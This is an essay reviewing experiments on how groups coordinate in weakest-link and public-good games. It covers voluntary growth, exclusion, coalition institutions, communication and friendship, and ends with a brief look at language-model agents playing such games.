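People can form large efficient groups on their own if a larger group pays each member more and members can get away from people who hold the group back. In Weber's experiment, the experimenter set the growth path, so the founders had no say in whether to grow. Given the choice, they would have had good reason not to.

### Why admit anyone?

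In Weber's game, each member of an efficient group earns $0.90 a round, whether the group has two people or twelve. A third player cannot raise a pair's earnings but could easily lower them. If twelve people could group themselves freely, they would do best as six pairs, because everyone could then earn $0.90 with little risk.

Charness and Yang (2008), in *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision*, make the same point about Weber's experiments. They suspect that large groups are harder to sustain in this game partly because people can already earn the maximum in a small group. For a group to grow voluntarily, there must be economies of scale, so that each member earns more as the group gets larger.

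How large this benefit has to be depends on the risk. Suppose a group at 7 is deciding whether to admit one person and expects to play ten more rounds. If the newcomer chooses 7, the larger group earns each member a bonus in every round. If the newcomer chooses a lower number, the incumbents lose money in the first round, then follow the newcomer down and stay there without a bonus. For an incumbent who cares only about average earnings, admission is worthwhile if

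bonus ≥ (chance of a fall ÷ chance of no fall) × average loss per round

With Weber's payoffs, a fall to 5 costs each incumbent $0.40 in the first round and $0.20 in each of the other nine, or $0.22 a round on average. A fall to 1 costs $0.66 a round. The table shows the smallest worthwhile bonus, in cents per round. The last column is for the case where the incumbents can leave the newcomer after one bad round and go back to 7.

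| Chance that the newcomer lowers the minimum | Falls to 6 | Falls to 5 | Falls to 1 | Falls to 1, but incumbents can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 5.5 | 16.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 22.0 | 66.0 | 12.0 |

In Weber's sessions, the minimum fell in 21 percent of the rounds in which someone joined, so the 20 percent row is a reasonable guide. If a fall to 1 is permanent, the bonus has to be 16.5 cents, or 18 percent of what members already earn, for growth to be worthwhile. If the incumbents can leave, 3 cents is enough, assuming they trust one another enough to return to 7 at once.

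### Seed groups

In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), Yang, Xu, Meng and Tang had people play a weakest-link game with economies of scale and let them leave or merge their groups. Large efficient groups came to prevail in most communities. Unlike Weber's groups, these grew without an experimenter or manager deciding when.

Yang and colleagues attribute this success to the formation of seed groups, whose members seem to share a norm of choosing the highest effort and to trust one another not to panic when the minimum occasionally drops. Players who were doubtful at first eventually adopted the norm too.

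Not panicking would matter because retreating after one member's slip prolongs the loss. At Weber's payoffs, if one member of a group at 7 slips to 5 for a single round, the others each earn $0.50 that round instead of $0.90. If everyone chooses 7 in the next round, they earn $0.90 again, and the slip has cost them $0.40 each. If they all retreat to 5, they each earn $0.70, which is $0.20 less than at 7, in every round they stay there.

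But a member who ignores the dip loses money if anyone else retreats, so the norm works only if members trust one another to follow it. They must also judge the group by its long record rather than its last round, which players in Crawford's model cannot do.

This explanation fits the results, but it is hard to confirm. Any group that survives a few dips will look as though its members trusted one another, even if they were lucky that nobody overreacted. Yang and colleagues say only that the seed groups "seem" to set this norm.

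The options to leave and merge might lead doubters to change their minds. A cautious player in a group that chooses low numbers can see that others are earning more, but to share in those earnings, she has to be a partner they will accept. If she joins them and then chooses a low number, they can leave. Riedl and colleagues saw something similar when they let players choose their partners by mutual consent.

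### When free riding pays

One of the same researchers had already tested voluntary growth in a public-good game, where the incentives are worse for cooperation. In *Starting small toward voluntary formation of efficient large groups in public goods* (Charness and Yang, 2014), players could leave groups, expel members and merge groups. The average contribution was very high. The details are in the 2008 working paper.

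The experimenters divided players into societies of nine, each starting as three groups of three. In every round, each player received 25 tokens and chose how many to put into a group account. The experimenters multiplied the account by a factor that rose with group size, from 1.455 for three people to 2.577 for nine, and divided the result equally among the members. Groups stayed together for three rounds. Then came three steps:

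1. Players saw the average contribution of each member of their own group and of every other group as a whole. Anyone could leave.
2. Those who stayed voted on one another, and a majority could expel a member.
3. The remaining groups and single players voted on whom to merge with. A merger needed the approval of at least 60 percent of the members on each side.

The computer put most leftover players into groups of two or three. If only one was left over, that player played alone and earned 25 tokens a round. After 15 rounds, the players got new identification numbers, went back to groups of three, and played another 15 rounds.

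The table shows what players earn per round at different group sizes, in tokens.

| Group size | Each member, if all contribute 25 | Full contributor, if one member gives nothing | The member who gives nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 33 | 17 | 42 |
| 3 | 36 | 24 | 49 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 55 |
| 6 | 48 | 40 | 65 |
| 9 | 64 | 57 | 82 |

Whatever the group's size, a player earns more by free riding. In a group of nine where everyone else contributes fully, a player earns 82 tokens by giving nothing and 64 by giving everything. In a weakest-link group where everyone chooses 7, nobody can gain by choosing less. The players who built large groups in this experiment therefore overcame an incentive to free ride as well as doubt about what others would do, so their success is stronger evidence about incentives than success in a weakest-link game.

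This result is weaker evidence about tacit coordination, because one low contributor does little damage in a large group. In a group of nine with one low contributor, the other eight earn 57 tokens instead of 64, about 11 percent less. In a weakest-link group, one such player could wipe out nearly all the others' earnings. Players in the public-good game could also see who was contributing little and wait for the next vote while still earning a good return.

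The groups grew quickly. By the fourth of the five stages, six of the seven societies had a group of at least seven people. Excluding single players and the last stage of each half, members contributed 91 percent of their tokens. When the experimenters fixed the groups' size and membership, contributions fell to between 20 and 30 percent by the end.

Economies of scale also made expulsion a bigger threat as groups grew. A player who is expelled from a fully cooperative group and then earns 25 tokens alone loses about 11 tokens a round if the group had three members and about 39 if it had nine.

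Expelled players could earn their way back. Counting a further treatment described below, 39 of the 117 players in the societies that formed their own groups contributed little at first but a lot by late in the second half. One gave an average of 4.7 of their 25 tokens in the first three rounds and all 25 in every round from the thirteenth to the end. Charness and Yang acknowledge that their cut-off for counting such players is somewhat arbitrary, but permanent expulsion would presumably have shut out many people who later became good members.

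However, cooperation depended on players expecting another vote. Going into the final three rounds, they knew there would be no more votes, and the share who gave nothing rose to 20, 27 and finally 46 percent. Much the same happened in the Amsterdam experiment when workers became permanent. Charness and Yang suggest that some free riders had been posing as cooperators and stopped once it no longer benefited them, and that others stopped cooperating in response.

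### What a second start changes

Groups grew faster after the restart halfway through. No society had a group of seven or more after the first vote of the first half, but five of the seven societies did after the first vote of the second half. Of the 16 mergers between groups at the first opportunity, 11 were in the second half. Players had apparently learned that large groups and early mergers were worthwhile.

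Yang and colleagues also found that players in their weakest-link game succeeded faster after a restart. Two of Weber's managers did better on their second attempt too, but they deliberately grew their groups more slowly, while Yang's players grew theirs faster. A restart seems to help because people can use what they learned without being stuck in the group where they learned it. The right pace may then depend on how much experience they share.

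With experience, more players also learned that the last stage was a good time to free-ride. In the last three rounds of the first half, 21 percent of players gave nothing. At the end of the second half, the share was more than twice as high.

### What if size stops paying?

Charness and Yang tested the role of economies of scale in a further treatment with six societies, where the multiplier stopped rising once a group had four members. Members of a group of nine that contributed fully then earned 40 tokens each, the same as in a group of four.

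| | Benefit rises up to nine members | Benefit stops rising at four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average contribution | 91% | 84% |
| Times a society had a group of five or more | 54 of 56 | 17 of 48 |
| Groups of four or more that stayed intact until the next stage | 32 of 41 | 15 of 35 |

The first two rows leave out either the opening stage of each half, when the players had not yet formed their own groups, or the final stage, when they had no further votes. Large groups were more common in every session with the full benefit than in any session with the cap (one-tailed p = 0.029). Under the cap, six groups with more than five members could have stayed together, and none did.

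Contributions, by contrast, fell only slightly. Being able to leave a group or expel members was enough to get most people to contribute, but it gave them no reason to form large groups. This is the best evidence that economies of scale drive voluntary growth, though it comes from a public-good game. In a weakest-link game, where a newcomer can do far more damage, members should need at least as much encouragement to admit one.

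An earlier weakest-link experiment, *Can Endogenous Group Formation Prevent Coordination Failure?* (Raab, 2005), gave groups no benefit from size and no control over who joined. Each of its six sessions had 14 students, who started in two groups of seven. In each of the next nine rounds, every student could choose which group to play in, knowing both groups' past minima and sizes.

In theory, this freedom should have led everyone to choose 7. If players moved to whichever group had the higher minimum, the other would shrink to one person, who could safely choose 7. Everyone else would then have a reason to follow.

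In practice, no group had a minimum above 4, and by the last round 83 percent of the players were in groups with a minimum of 1. The results did not differ significantly from those of fixed groups of seven in an earlier study. Between five and six of the 14 students switched groups in a typical round, but the students did not gather in one group. From the fifth round on, the larger group had only about 8.5 members on average, so the other group was seldom small enough for someone to start again safely.

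Free movement worked much better when the median effort set the payoff. In Raab's eight sessions with that rule, 93 percent of players ended up in a group with a median effort of 7, compared with 50 percent when they could not change groups. A few cautious people could follow the others into a successful group without ruining it. Under the minimum rule, a single cautious person could ruin the group, and its members could not keep anyone out.

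*Coordination with endogenous groups* (Chen, 2017) found, by contrast, that giving players some choice over their group improved coordination in a weakest-link experiment. So the effect of choice must depend on the rules. Raab's design lacked both economies of scale and consent to entry, so we can't tell from it which would have helped more.

### Why do some groups stop early?

Economies of scale do not guarantee that groups will grow. In the experiment by Ranehill and colleagues, the groups that voted on newcomers would have earned more by growing to six members if everyone had contributed fully, but most stopped growing well short of six.

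Their caution makes sense if each admission has to leave the founders no worse off. In a pair where both members contribute all 20 of their units, each earns 26.2. If a third person joins, each founder earns 29.2 when the newcomer contributes fully, but only 19.4 when the newcomer contributes nothing. The founders break even when the newcomer contributes 14 units, but the newcomers came from groups that had been contributing far less than that.

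Later members don't have to contribute as much for the group to gain from admitting them. Five full contributors gain from admitting a sixth member as long as that person contributes more than 8 units. A pair that looks only one step ahead may therefore never reach the size at which growth becomes easy.

The voters also could not identify or expel a low contributor, because they saw only average contributions and entry was permanent. The players in Charness and Yang's experiment could do both, and they were much more willing to let their groups grow. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the size of the benefit, but the contrast fits the earlier calculation, in which the option to leave made a small bonus sufficient.

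In all these experiments, players formed their own groups under rules the experimenters supplied. Outside the laboratory, people often have to agree on the rules as well, and this gets harder as groups get larger. *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) studied groups that could set up an institution to punish free riders in a public-good game. Larger groups were about 45 percent more likely to fail to set one up, although individual preferences were similar. This was partly because people who had declined to take part became more reluctant to change their minds. A group that expects to need rules for admission and expulsion may therefore find it easier to agree on them while it is still small.

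## What if outsiders cannot be shut out?

On Anarchia, people cannot cut a neighbour with a low dike off from the island, so exclusion, the strongest remedy in the earlier experiments, is not available. Caparrós and Finus (2020) argue in *The Corona-Pandemic* that countries face much the same problem with a contagious disease, because an outbreak in one puts all the others at risk. Many countries tried a form of exclusion in 2020 by restricting travel, but Caparrós and Finus question how well this could work for long in such a connected world.

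People willing to try hard can still band together and hope the rest follow. Caparrós and colleagues tested whether this helps in groups of eight. The lowest effort among all eight people, including any who had not joined, set everyone's benefit.

### Joining, confirming and proposing

Caparrós and colleagues call the voluntary group an institution. It had no power to punish anyone, and players decided afresh in every round whether to form it. There were three stages:

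1. Each player announced whether they wanted to join.
2. Everyone learned how many had volunteered, and each volunteer then confirmed or withdrew. If even one withdrew, no institution formed and all eight players chose separately.
3. Each member proposed a number from 1 to 7, and the lowest proposal automatically became every member's choice. Outsiders chose their own numbers without knowing what the members had adopted.

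The automatic choice protects members from one another's low proposals. Under van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs, a player in the ordinary game who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 3 earns 50 points, but would have earned 90 by choosing 3. If all eight players are members, someone who proposes 7 when another member proposes 3 has her effort set to 3 and earns the 90, so proposing 7 can never lower her earnings.

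Members have no such protection from outsiders. If seven members adopt 7 and the eighth player stays out and chooses 3, each member earns 50.

The experiment involved 272 people at the University of Innsbruck, in 34 groups of eight. (The article's summary table gives a total of 17 groups, but its rows add up to 34.) Each group stayed together for 20 rounds. Half played the ordinary game throughout, while the other half played it for ten rounds and could then form an institution in each of the last ten.

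Some groups played with the standard payoffs, and others played a riskier version in which anyone who chose a number above the minimum earned nothing. A player who chose 7 when the minimum was 6 earned 110 points under the standard payoffs and zero in the riskier version. In both versions, everyone earned 130 if all chose 7 and 70 if all chose 1.

### What the groups did

Nine groups with standard payoffs had 90 opportunities to form an institution over ten rounds. The eight groups with riskier payoffs had 80.

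| | Standard payoffs | Riskier payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least two players volunteered | 90 of 90 | 78 of 80 |
| All volunteers confirmed | 80 of 90 | 48 of 78 |
| Confirmed when all eight had volunteered | 41 of 44 | 45 of 46 |
| Confirmed when fewer had volunteered | 39 of 46 | 3 of 32 |
| Average minimum with all eight as members | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Average minimum in rounds 11–20, institution possible | 4.4 | 3.5 |
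| Average minimum in rounds 11–20, no institution possible | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Under the standard payoffs, groups that could form an institution had a much higher minimum than groups that could not (p = 0.01, counting each group once). By the payoff formula, players with the option earned about 100 points a round. Players without it earned about 68, slightly less than they would have earned if everyone had chosen 1.

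The gap in minima under the riskier payoffs could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The p-value is this high partly because one group without the institution chose 7 in all 20 rounds. Leaving that group out lowers it to 0.03, but the average choice still doesn't differ significantly.

The institution stopped the usual decline. In rounds 11 to 20, average choices kept falling in the groups that could not form one but showed no downward trend in the groups that could. It is less clear whether the institution reversed earlier declines. Under the riskier payoffs, the minimum was higher in round 20 than in round 10, just before the institution became available (p = 0.05). Under the standard payoffs, the difference was not significant. With nine groups, the test could easily have missed a real rise, but these groups may also have been doing better than the comparison groups before they could form an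 institution.

### Is a partial core worth having?

Players with standard payoffs confirmed 85 percent of the institutions that lacked full membership, while players with riskier payoffs confirmed 9 percent. Institutions with full membership therefore made up 51 percent of those confirmed under the standard payoffs and 94 percent under the riskier ones. These figures come from repeated decisions in only 17 groups, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent decisions would be, but the gap is very large.

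A calculation helps explain it. Suppose each outsider is equally likely to choose any number from 1 to 7, and the members adopt the number with the highest expected earnings for them.

| Outsiders | Best number, standard payoffs | Expected earnings | Best number, riskier payoffs | Expected earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 130 | 7 | 130 |
| 1 | 4 | 83 | 1 | 70 |
| 2 | 3 | 75 | 1 | 70 |
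| 3 | 2 | 73 | 1 | 70 |
| 4 | 2 | 71 | 1 | 70 |
| 5 or 6 | 1 | 70 | 1 | 70 |

Under the standard payoffs, members can gain a little by aiming for a middling number, because they lose only part of their earnings if an outsider chooses slightly less. Under the riskier payoffs, they lose everything if there is any shortfall, so a single unpredictable outsider makes 1 the best choice and an incomplete institution no better than none. Even under the standard payoffs, most of the benefit comes when the last outsider joins, which raises expected earnings from 83 to 130.

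Real outsiders were less erratic than this, at least under the standard payoffs. The averages in the results table imply that the minimum was about 3.4 in the 49 cases without full membership, more than twice the average in groups that never had the option of forming an institution. In 39 of those 49 cases, the institution was incomplete. A partial core may have encouraged the outsiders, but the groups that formed one may just have contained more trusting people.

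With riskier payoffs, the averages imply that the minimum was 1 in all 35 cases without full membership. The volunteers withdrew when someone stayed out, which in effect made membership all-or-nothing. This protected them from losses but left the whole group at the lowest equilibrium for that round.

Refusing to form incomplete institutions may also have put pressure on the people who stayed out. Under the riskier payoffs, full membership became more common over the ten rounds, and no incomplete institutions formed after round 13. From round 15, the full institutions had an average minimum of 6. Under the standard payoffs, where players tolerated outsiders, full membership became less common over time. The experiment cannot separate the effect of refusing incomplete institutions from the effect of the payoffs, because no treatment required players to refuse or accept them.

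### Why did full membership fall short of 7?

When all eight players had joined, nobody could lose by proposing 7, yet the minimum averaged only about 5.5. Under the riskier payoffs, the minimum varied almost as much as it could with that average, so most of the full institutions must have had minimums at or near 7, and most of the rest near 1.

Several standard theories that allow for occasional mistakes predict a different result, with full membership and an effort of 7. A member who proposes 7 loses nothing if the others propose 3 as usual, and gains if they all happen to propose more. Similar reasoning leads everyone to join and confirm. Ordinary Nash equilibrium allows almost any outcome here, because if all eight members propose 3, nobody gains by switching to 7 alone.

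In the ordinary game, the possibility of mistakes has the opposite effect, because someone who chooses 7 earns less if anyone else chooses a lower number by mistake. Two of the theories, including one that assumes nearly perfect rationality, predict that everyone chooses 1 without an institution.

But the incentive to propose 7 can be extremely small. Suppose the other seven members intend to propose 3, but each has a 10 percent chance of proposing 7 by mistake. All seven would make that mistake one time in ten million, so proposing 7 instead of 3 would raise a player's expected earnings by about 0.000004 points. Mistaken proposals between 3 and 7 would add a little more. A player who calculated perfectly would still propose 7, but someone who has just played ten discouraging rounds might well propose 3 out of habit.

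A few such people are enough to hold a group back, because the lowest proposal binds everyone.

Caparrós and colleagues therefore turned to a quantal response model, in which players make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. A player's chance of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(λ × expected earnings from that option)

where λ measures how sensitive players are to earnings. If λ is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they nearly always choose the best option. The estimate for the standard-payoff groups with an institution was 0.0435, which means that players choose an option worth 40 points less than the best one about 18 percent as often. The model predicts that nearly everyone in a full institution proposes 7 only if λ is about 20 times as high.

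The table compares the model's predictions with the average choice in the last five rounds.

| | Actual average | Predicted average | 95% interval for the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, no institution | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.4–2.6 |
| Standard, institution possible | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.9–3.7 |
| Riskier, no institution | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1–2.6 |
| Riskier, institution possible | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.0–4.0 |

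This model can explain how an institution helps without fully succeeding, which the other theories cannot. But it greatly underestimates how much the institution helped under the standard payoffs, and its best estimate of the improvement under the riskier payoffs is zero. Caparrós and colleagues therefore give the model too much credit when they conclude that only it can explain their data.

One reason is that, at the estimated λ, the model's players volunteer about half the time, so all eight would volunteer in only 0.4 percent of rounds. Real players in the standard-payoff groups volunteered 83 percent of the time, and all eight did so in 49 percent of rounds. People seem to have recognised that volunteering was a good idea much more readily than the model predicts.

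### The cost of unanimity

The rules made joining safe, since nobody had to belong to an institution they thought too small or accept a higher number than they had proposed. But the rules also gave every member a veto, and someone is more likely to use it in a larger group.

Detemple and Kosfeld used the same rule for joining and confirming in a public-good game with groups of four, eight and twelve. Members had to contribute everything they had, and outsiders could free-ride. Institutions formed in 41 percent of rounds in groups of four, 15 percent in groups of eight and 11 percent in groups of twelve.

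At every group size, about a fifth of the players always voted against institutions that included at least three-quarters of the group but not everyone. At least one such player was in 42 percent of the groups of four, 77 percent of the groups of eight and 90 percent of the groups of twelve.

After a vote blocked a nearly complete institution, the people who had stayed out volunteered in the next round 45 percent of the time in groups of four and 28 percent of the time in the larger groups. This counts against the idea that all-or-nothing membership reliably pressures people to join.

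The groups of eight in Innsbruck formed institutions far more often, probably in part because their outsiders could not free-ride. Someone who stayed out and chose 3 limited everyone's benefit to 3, including their own. By joining and proposing 3, they could have had the same influence without any risk of paying for more effort than the other members adopted. Unanimity may therefore be less of an obstacle in weakest-link problems, although no weakest-link experiment seems to have tested unanimity in groups larger than eight.

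### When members want different things

Everyone in the Innsbruck experiment earned the most when all eight chose 7, but members of a real coalition may disagree about how much effort is worthwhile. The researchers also ran treatments with players who differed from one another. The results are in the raw data, *Data to Institution formation in weakest-link game* (2025), but not in the article, so theory is still the main guide to this case.

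In *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2020) studied which coalitions would hold together. In their model, set out earlier in a working paper of the same title (Caparrós and Finus, 2016), each player has an ideal level of effort. Beyond that level, more effort would make that player worse off even if everyone else matched it. Without a coalition, the player with the lowest ideal level sets the minimum for all.

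A coalition chooses the effort that maximises its members' combined payoff. It is stable if no member would gain by leaving while the others stayed together, and no outsider would gain by joining.

Identical players all have the same ideal level, so the model implies that they don't need a coalition. This assumes that they always find the best equilibrium, which large laboratory groups rarely do. The working paper also considers the case where coordination gets worse as the number of independent decision-makers grows, with a coalition counting as one. Identical players then have a reason to form a coalition, and the only stable one includes everybody. The riskier-payoff groups in Innsbruck moved towards this outcome, but the standard-payoff groups moved away from it.

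If players differ, a coalition that raises the minimum asks the least interested members to do more than they want. Suppose each of three countries has the payoff

ideal level × lowest effort − ½ × (own effort)²

The table compares two sets of countries with the same average ideal level.

| Ideal levels | Minimum without a coalition | Minimum if all three join | Change in combined payoff | Change for each country with the lowest ideal |
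| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 5 and 5 | 2 | 4 | +6.0 | −2.0 |
| 3, 3 and 6 | 3 | 4 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

In both cases, a country with the lowest ideal level does better by leaving, and the minimum then falls back to where it started. Caparrós and Finus prove that, in general, no coalition that raises the minimum is stable unless members can compensate one another. Another possible remedy is therefore to pay the weaker members, which ensures that at least one such coalition is stable, though it may not include everyone.

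In the first example, payments could not keep all three countries in the coalition. The country with an ideal of 2 needs 2 units to stay. Each of the other two earns 12 in the coalition before any payment and could earn about 11.4 by leaving, because the remaining pair would still choose an effort of 3.5, so together they can pay at most 1.25 units. In the second example, the country with an ideal of 6 earns 16 in the coalition and 13.5 outside it, so it can pay the 1 unit that the others need in total.

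Caparrós and Finus find that coalitions tend to be most stable when the less interested members want nearly as much effort as the coalition chooses, and one member wants far more. But these coalitions tend to gain the least, since the lowest effort would not have been very low without them. A country that wants far less effort than the others holds the lowest effort down the most by staying out, but it needs the largest payment to join.

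## Do these results hold outside the laboratory?

Weber's players were strangers who could not talk, faced identical payoffs and played in groups of at most twelve. A firm or an alliance can be much larger. Its members talk, often know one another already, and may disagree about how much effort is worthwhile, as the countries in Caparrós and Finus's model do. Larger size may make growing a group harder in practice than in the laboratory, but growing it slowly may sometimes be unnecessary when members can talk or already know one another.

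### Is a group of twelve large?

In *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) connected laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia to compare groups of 10 with groups of 78 to 90. The 1,246 participants played a bank-run game for 50 paid rounds.

Each player had one unit in a bank and chose whether to withdraw it or wait. Each player earned 2 if everyone waited and 1 if everyone withdrew. A player who withdrew while most others waited earned 1.54 in the riskier version of the game and 1.33 in the safer one. Withdrawals used up the bank's money, so waiting paid better only if fewer than 30 percent of the group withdrew in the riskier version, or fewer than half in the safer one. Before each round, everyone saw a forecast that few or many people would withdraw. The players knew the forecasts were random.

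The table shows what at least 80 percent of each group was doing in the last ten rounds.

| | Riskier version | Safer version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of 10 | 5 withdrew, 5 waited, 2 followed the forecasts | All 6 waited |
| Groups of 78–90 | All 8 withdrew | All 4 waited |

In the riskier version, the small groups were a poor guide to the large ones. The version published in 2023 reaches the same conclusion.

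The failure of large groups in this game is more surprising than their failure in a weakest-link game, because here a few cautious people can't ruin a large group. Suppose each of the other players independently withdraws with probability 0.2. In the riskier version, waiting is then the better choice about 74 percent of the time in a group of ten and 98 percent of the time in a group of 80, because the share who withdraw in a large group is nearly always close to 20 percent.

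As in van Huyck and colleagues' experiments, the difference between large and small groups appeared only after players had seen what others did. Withdrawal rates were similar in the first paid round. In the next round of the riskier version, 18 percent of players in large groups switched from waiting to withdrawing, compared with 10 percent in small groups.

Arifovic and colleagues offer two explanations and do not choose between them. The first is that people may trust a large group less. In a questionnaire afterwards, between 16 and 22 percent of players in the large, riskier groups said they had withdrawn at first for safety and might have switched later, while almost nobody in the small groups said this. The second is that each person is a smaller share of a large group, about 1 percent compared with 10 percent in a group of ten. When a small group is near the tipping point, a single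 player who starts waiting can tip it and show the others what she wants, but in a large group nobody would notice her.

None of these groups grew from a small core, so the experiment doesn't show that a group grown to 80 members would fail. But only three of the nine groups grown by Weber's method reached twelve members at full effort, and it would be rash to assume the method works as well at several times that size. The safer version is more encouraging because group size made no difference to its outcome, so a large group may gain more from making cooperation less risky than from any particular schedule of growth.

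### What if people can talk?

Weber studied coordination without communication, but founders, employees and governments can tell one another what they plan to do. It isn't obvious that this should help. Under Weber's payoffs, a player who plans to choose 4 earns $0.60 if everyone else chooses 4 or more, and less if anyone chooses a lower number. She therefore wants the others to choose high numbers whatever she plans to do herself, which gives her a reason to announce a 7 even if she doesn't mean it. But if the others believe her and choose 7, she earns $0.90 by choosing 7 too and $0.60 by choosing 4, so she then has a reason to keep her word.

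Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, tested this using van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs and groups of nine, a size at which groups that cannot communicate normally collapse. In eight groups, as in Fehr's merger experiment, every player announced a planned, non-binding choice before each of the eight rounds. Four other groups played without messages.

The messages helped groups reach the efficient equilibrium. Players often did what they had announced, although the announcements were not unanimous. Blume and Ortmann suggest that the risk in the game may explain this, since a message can reduce doubt without removing it.

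A promise should be more convincing if it gradually becomes binding, because someone who doesn't mean it then risks having to carry it out. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) let players in a weakest-link game communicate and gradually commit to what they said. In theory, this leaves the efficient outcome as the only equilibrium. In the experiment, it raised payoffs significantly and produced higher efficiency than several kinds of non-binding talk. The institution Caparrós and colleagues tested also made proposals binding, but all at once.

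People can also show their intentions by paying to take part. Blume and Ortmann describe earlier experiments on related coordination games in which players bid for the right to play, or paid a fixed fee, and then coordinated on the best outcome. If a place costs more than the poorer equilibria pay, someone who buys it presumably expects the group to reach a better one. A demanding entry requirement could work the same way for an organisation, even if newcomers learn nothing from it.

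How well talk works in really large groups is uncertain. Agranov, who reviews the experiments in *Communication in Games*, knows of none that directly tests whether group size changes the effect of talk. Across studies, talk seems to help more in pairs than in larger groups, but among the larger groups, the bigger ones seem to coordinate more easily. These studies differ in too many other ways to show whether group size is the cause.

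Agranov also finds that talk is much less effective when only one player would gain from moving to the efficient outcome. This is a serious limit for states, which seldom benefit equally from an agreement. But when members want the same thing, a few minutes of talk can achieve some of what took Weber's groups many rounds. None of these experiments combined talk with growth from a pair, so they do not show how much slow growth would add for a group that can already negotiate.

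### Do friends need to start small?

Some groups begin with more trust than strangers in a laboratory have. In *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022) recruited groups of four friends to play a weakest-link game with payoffs harsh enough that groups of strangers would probably have collapsed.

The researchers measured how close the friends were by asking each of them privately about each of the others. Participants represented each relationship by choosing one of seven pairs of circles, which ranged from barely connected to almost completely overlapping. They also rated from 1 to 7 to what extent they would use the word "we" for themselves and that person. The group's cohesion score was the average of all its members' ratings.

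Groups with low cohesion scores usually fell quickly to the lowest equilibrium, while groups with high scores typically reached better ones. The statistical model predicts that by the last round the least cohesive groups will almost certainly have a minimum effort of 1, and the most cohesive will almost never fall that low. Producing the same effort in a group without close ties would take large financial incentives. The pattern appeared again in a preregistered replication.

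Gächter and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlations. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be old friends, and groups of close friends may differ from other groups in ways the study did not measure. They did rule out some simpler explanations. The result was the same whether participants rated their friendships before or after playing, so success in the game did not create the closeness. Plans to share the winnings did not explain the result either. Cohesion seems to have worked mainly by changing what people expected of one another, with concern for the others' earnings playing only a small part, as one would expect if doubt is the main obstacle in these games.

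This gives a rival explanation for large efficient groups outside the laboratory. Perhaps the members of many such groups already had reasons to trust one another, so the groups did not need to grow carefully. A company whose first 20 employees all came from the same university department might have coordinated well from its first day. Finding that most successful firms started small would not settle the question, because the founders of small firms are often friends.

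Friendship can't explain Weber's own results, because his players were anonymous and the history and no-history groups still behaved very differently. Friendship is also hard to extend to large groups. A group of four contains 6 pairs of people, a group of twelve contains 66, and a group of 100 contains 4,950. Most members of a large organisation will never know one another well, so they need some other reason to expect cooperation, such as a public record of success. Slow growth and close ties may also support each other. A person who joins a group of five has time to get to know everyone before the next person arrives, but someone who joins along with 50 others does not.

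### What about AI agents?

One might expect copies of the same language model to coordinate even better than friends, since they tend to behave alike. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 openly available models play six economic games, including a ten-player weakest-link game. Players chose an effort from 0 to 10, which cost half as much as it could earn, as in Weber's game. Most runs lasted five rounds.

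The weakest-link game was the easiest of the six. About 64 percent of its results were near the best outcome, compared with 2.4 percent in a public-good game. Groups of ten people playing the weakest-link game without communication would normally do far worse. This fits the point that large groups struggle mainly when their members have to guess about each person separately. If the players make decisions in similar ways, a model that tends to choose a high number is probably playing with nine others that do too.

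Group size had no detectable effect, but Kumar and colleagues tried only a narrow range of sizes and estimated the effect across all six games together, so they could have missed an effect in the weakest-link game. When the models did real work, analysing data in teams, those that chose higher effort in that game tended to produce more accurate reports, but the reports were less complete and scored lower for quality.

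Group size did matter in another task, a number-guessing game where players received feedback only on the group as a whole. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared people and language models in this game. Both did worse in larger groups, and the decline was often steeper for the models. Some people, but none of the models, kept the same guess throughout a game, which left fewer players who had to adjust to one another. More people did this as groups got larger.

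Neither experiment added newcomers to an established group, and no experiment with language models seems to have tested this yet. Agents built on different models, or working for different owners, would have less in common than copies of one model, so the copies' success is weak evidence of how well such agents would cooperate.

### What if states want different things?

Political scientists have made a separate argument for starting small when states disagree about how much they should do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that an agreement will tend to end up deeper, meaning that it requires more of its members, if it begins with the states most committed to cooperation and admits the others in sequence than if it includes everybody from the start.

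Voting rules are one way this can happen. Suppose nine states prefer agreement depths of 1 to 9 respectively, and each would rather join at any depth than be left out. They begin with no agreement and change the depth one step at a time by voting. The table compares the results when all nine negotiate together and when the three keenest states begin and the others join later, in order of keenness.

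| Votes needed for a change | Final depth if all nine start together | Final depth if the three keenest start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority | 5 | 5 |
| Two-thirds | 4 | 6 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 7 |

If all nine states started together under unanimity, the least willing would block any depth above 1. If the three keenest start alone, they can agree on a depth of 7 and then veto any attempt by newcomers to lower it. Under a simple majority, the newcomers eventually have enough votes to lower the depth to what it would have been if all nine had started together. Starting small therefore helps in this example only if the rules make it hard to undo what the founders agreed.

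The advantage also depends on newcomers doing what they agreed to do. A state that joins at a depth of 7 because it dislikes being left out may comply poorly, and the founders' veto would not prevent this because it protects only the written rules.

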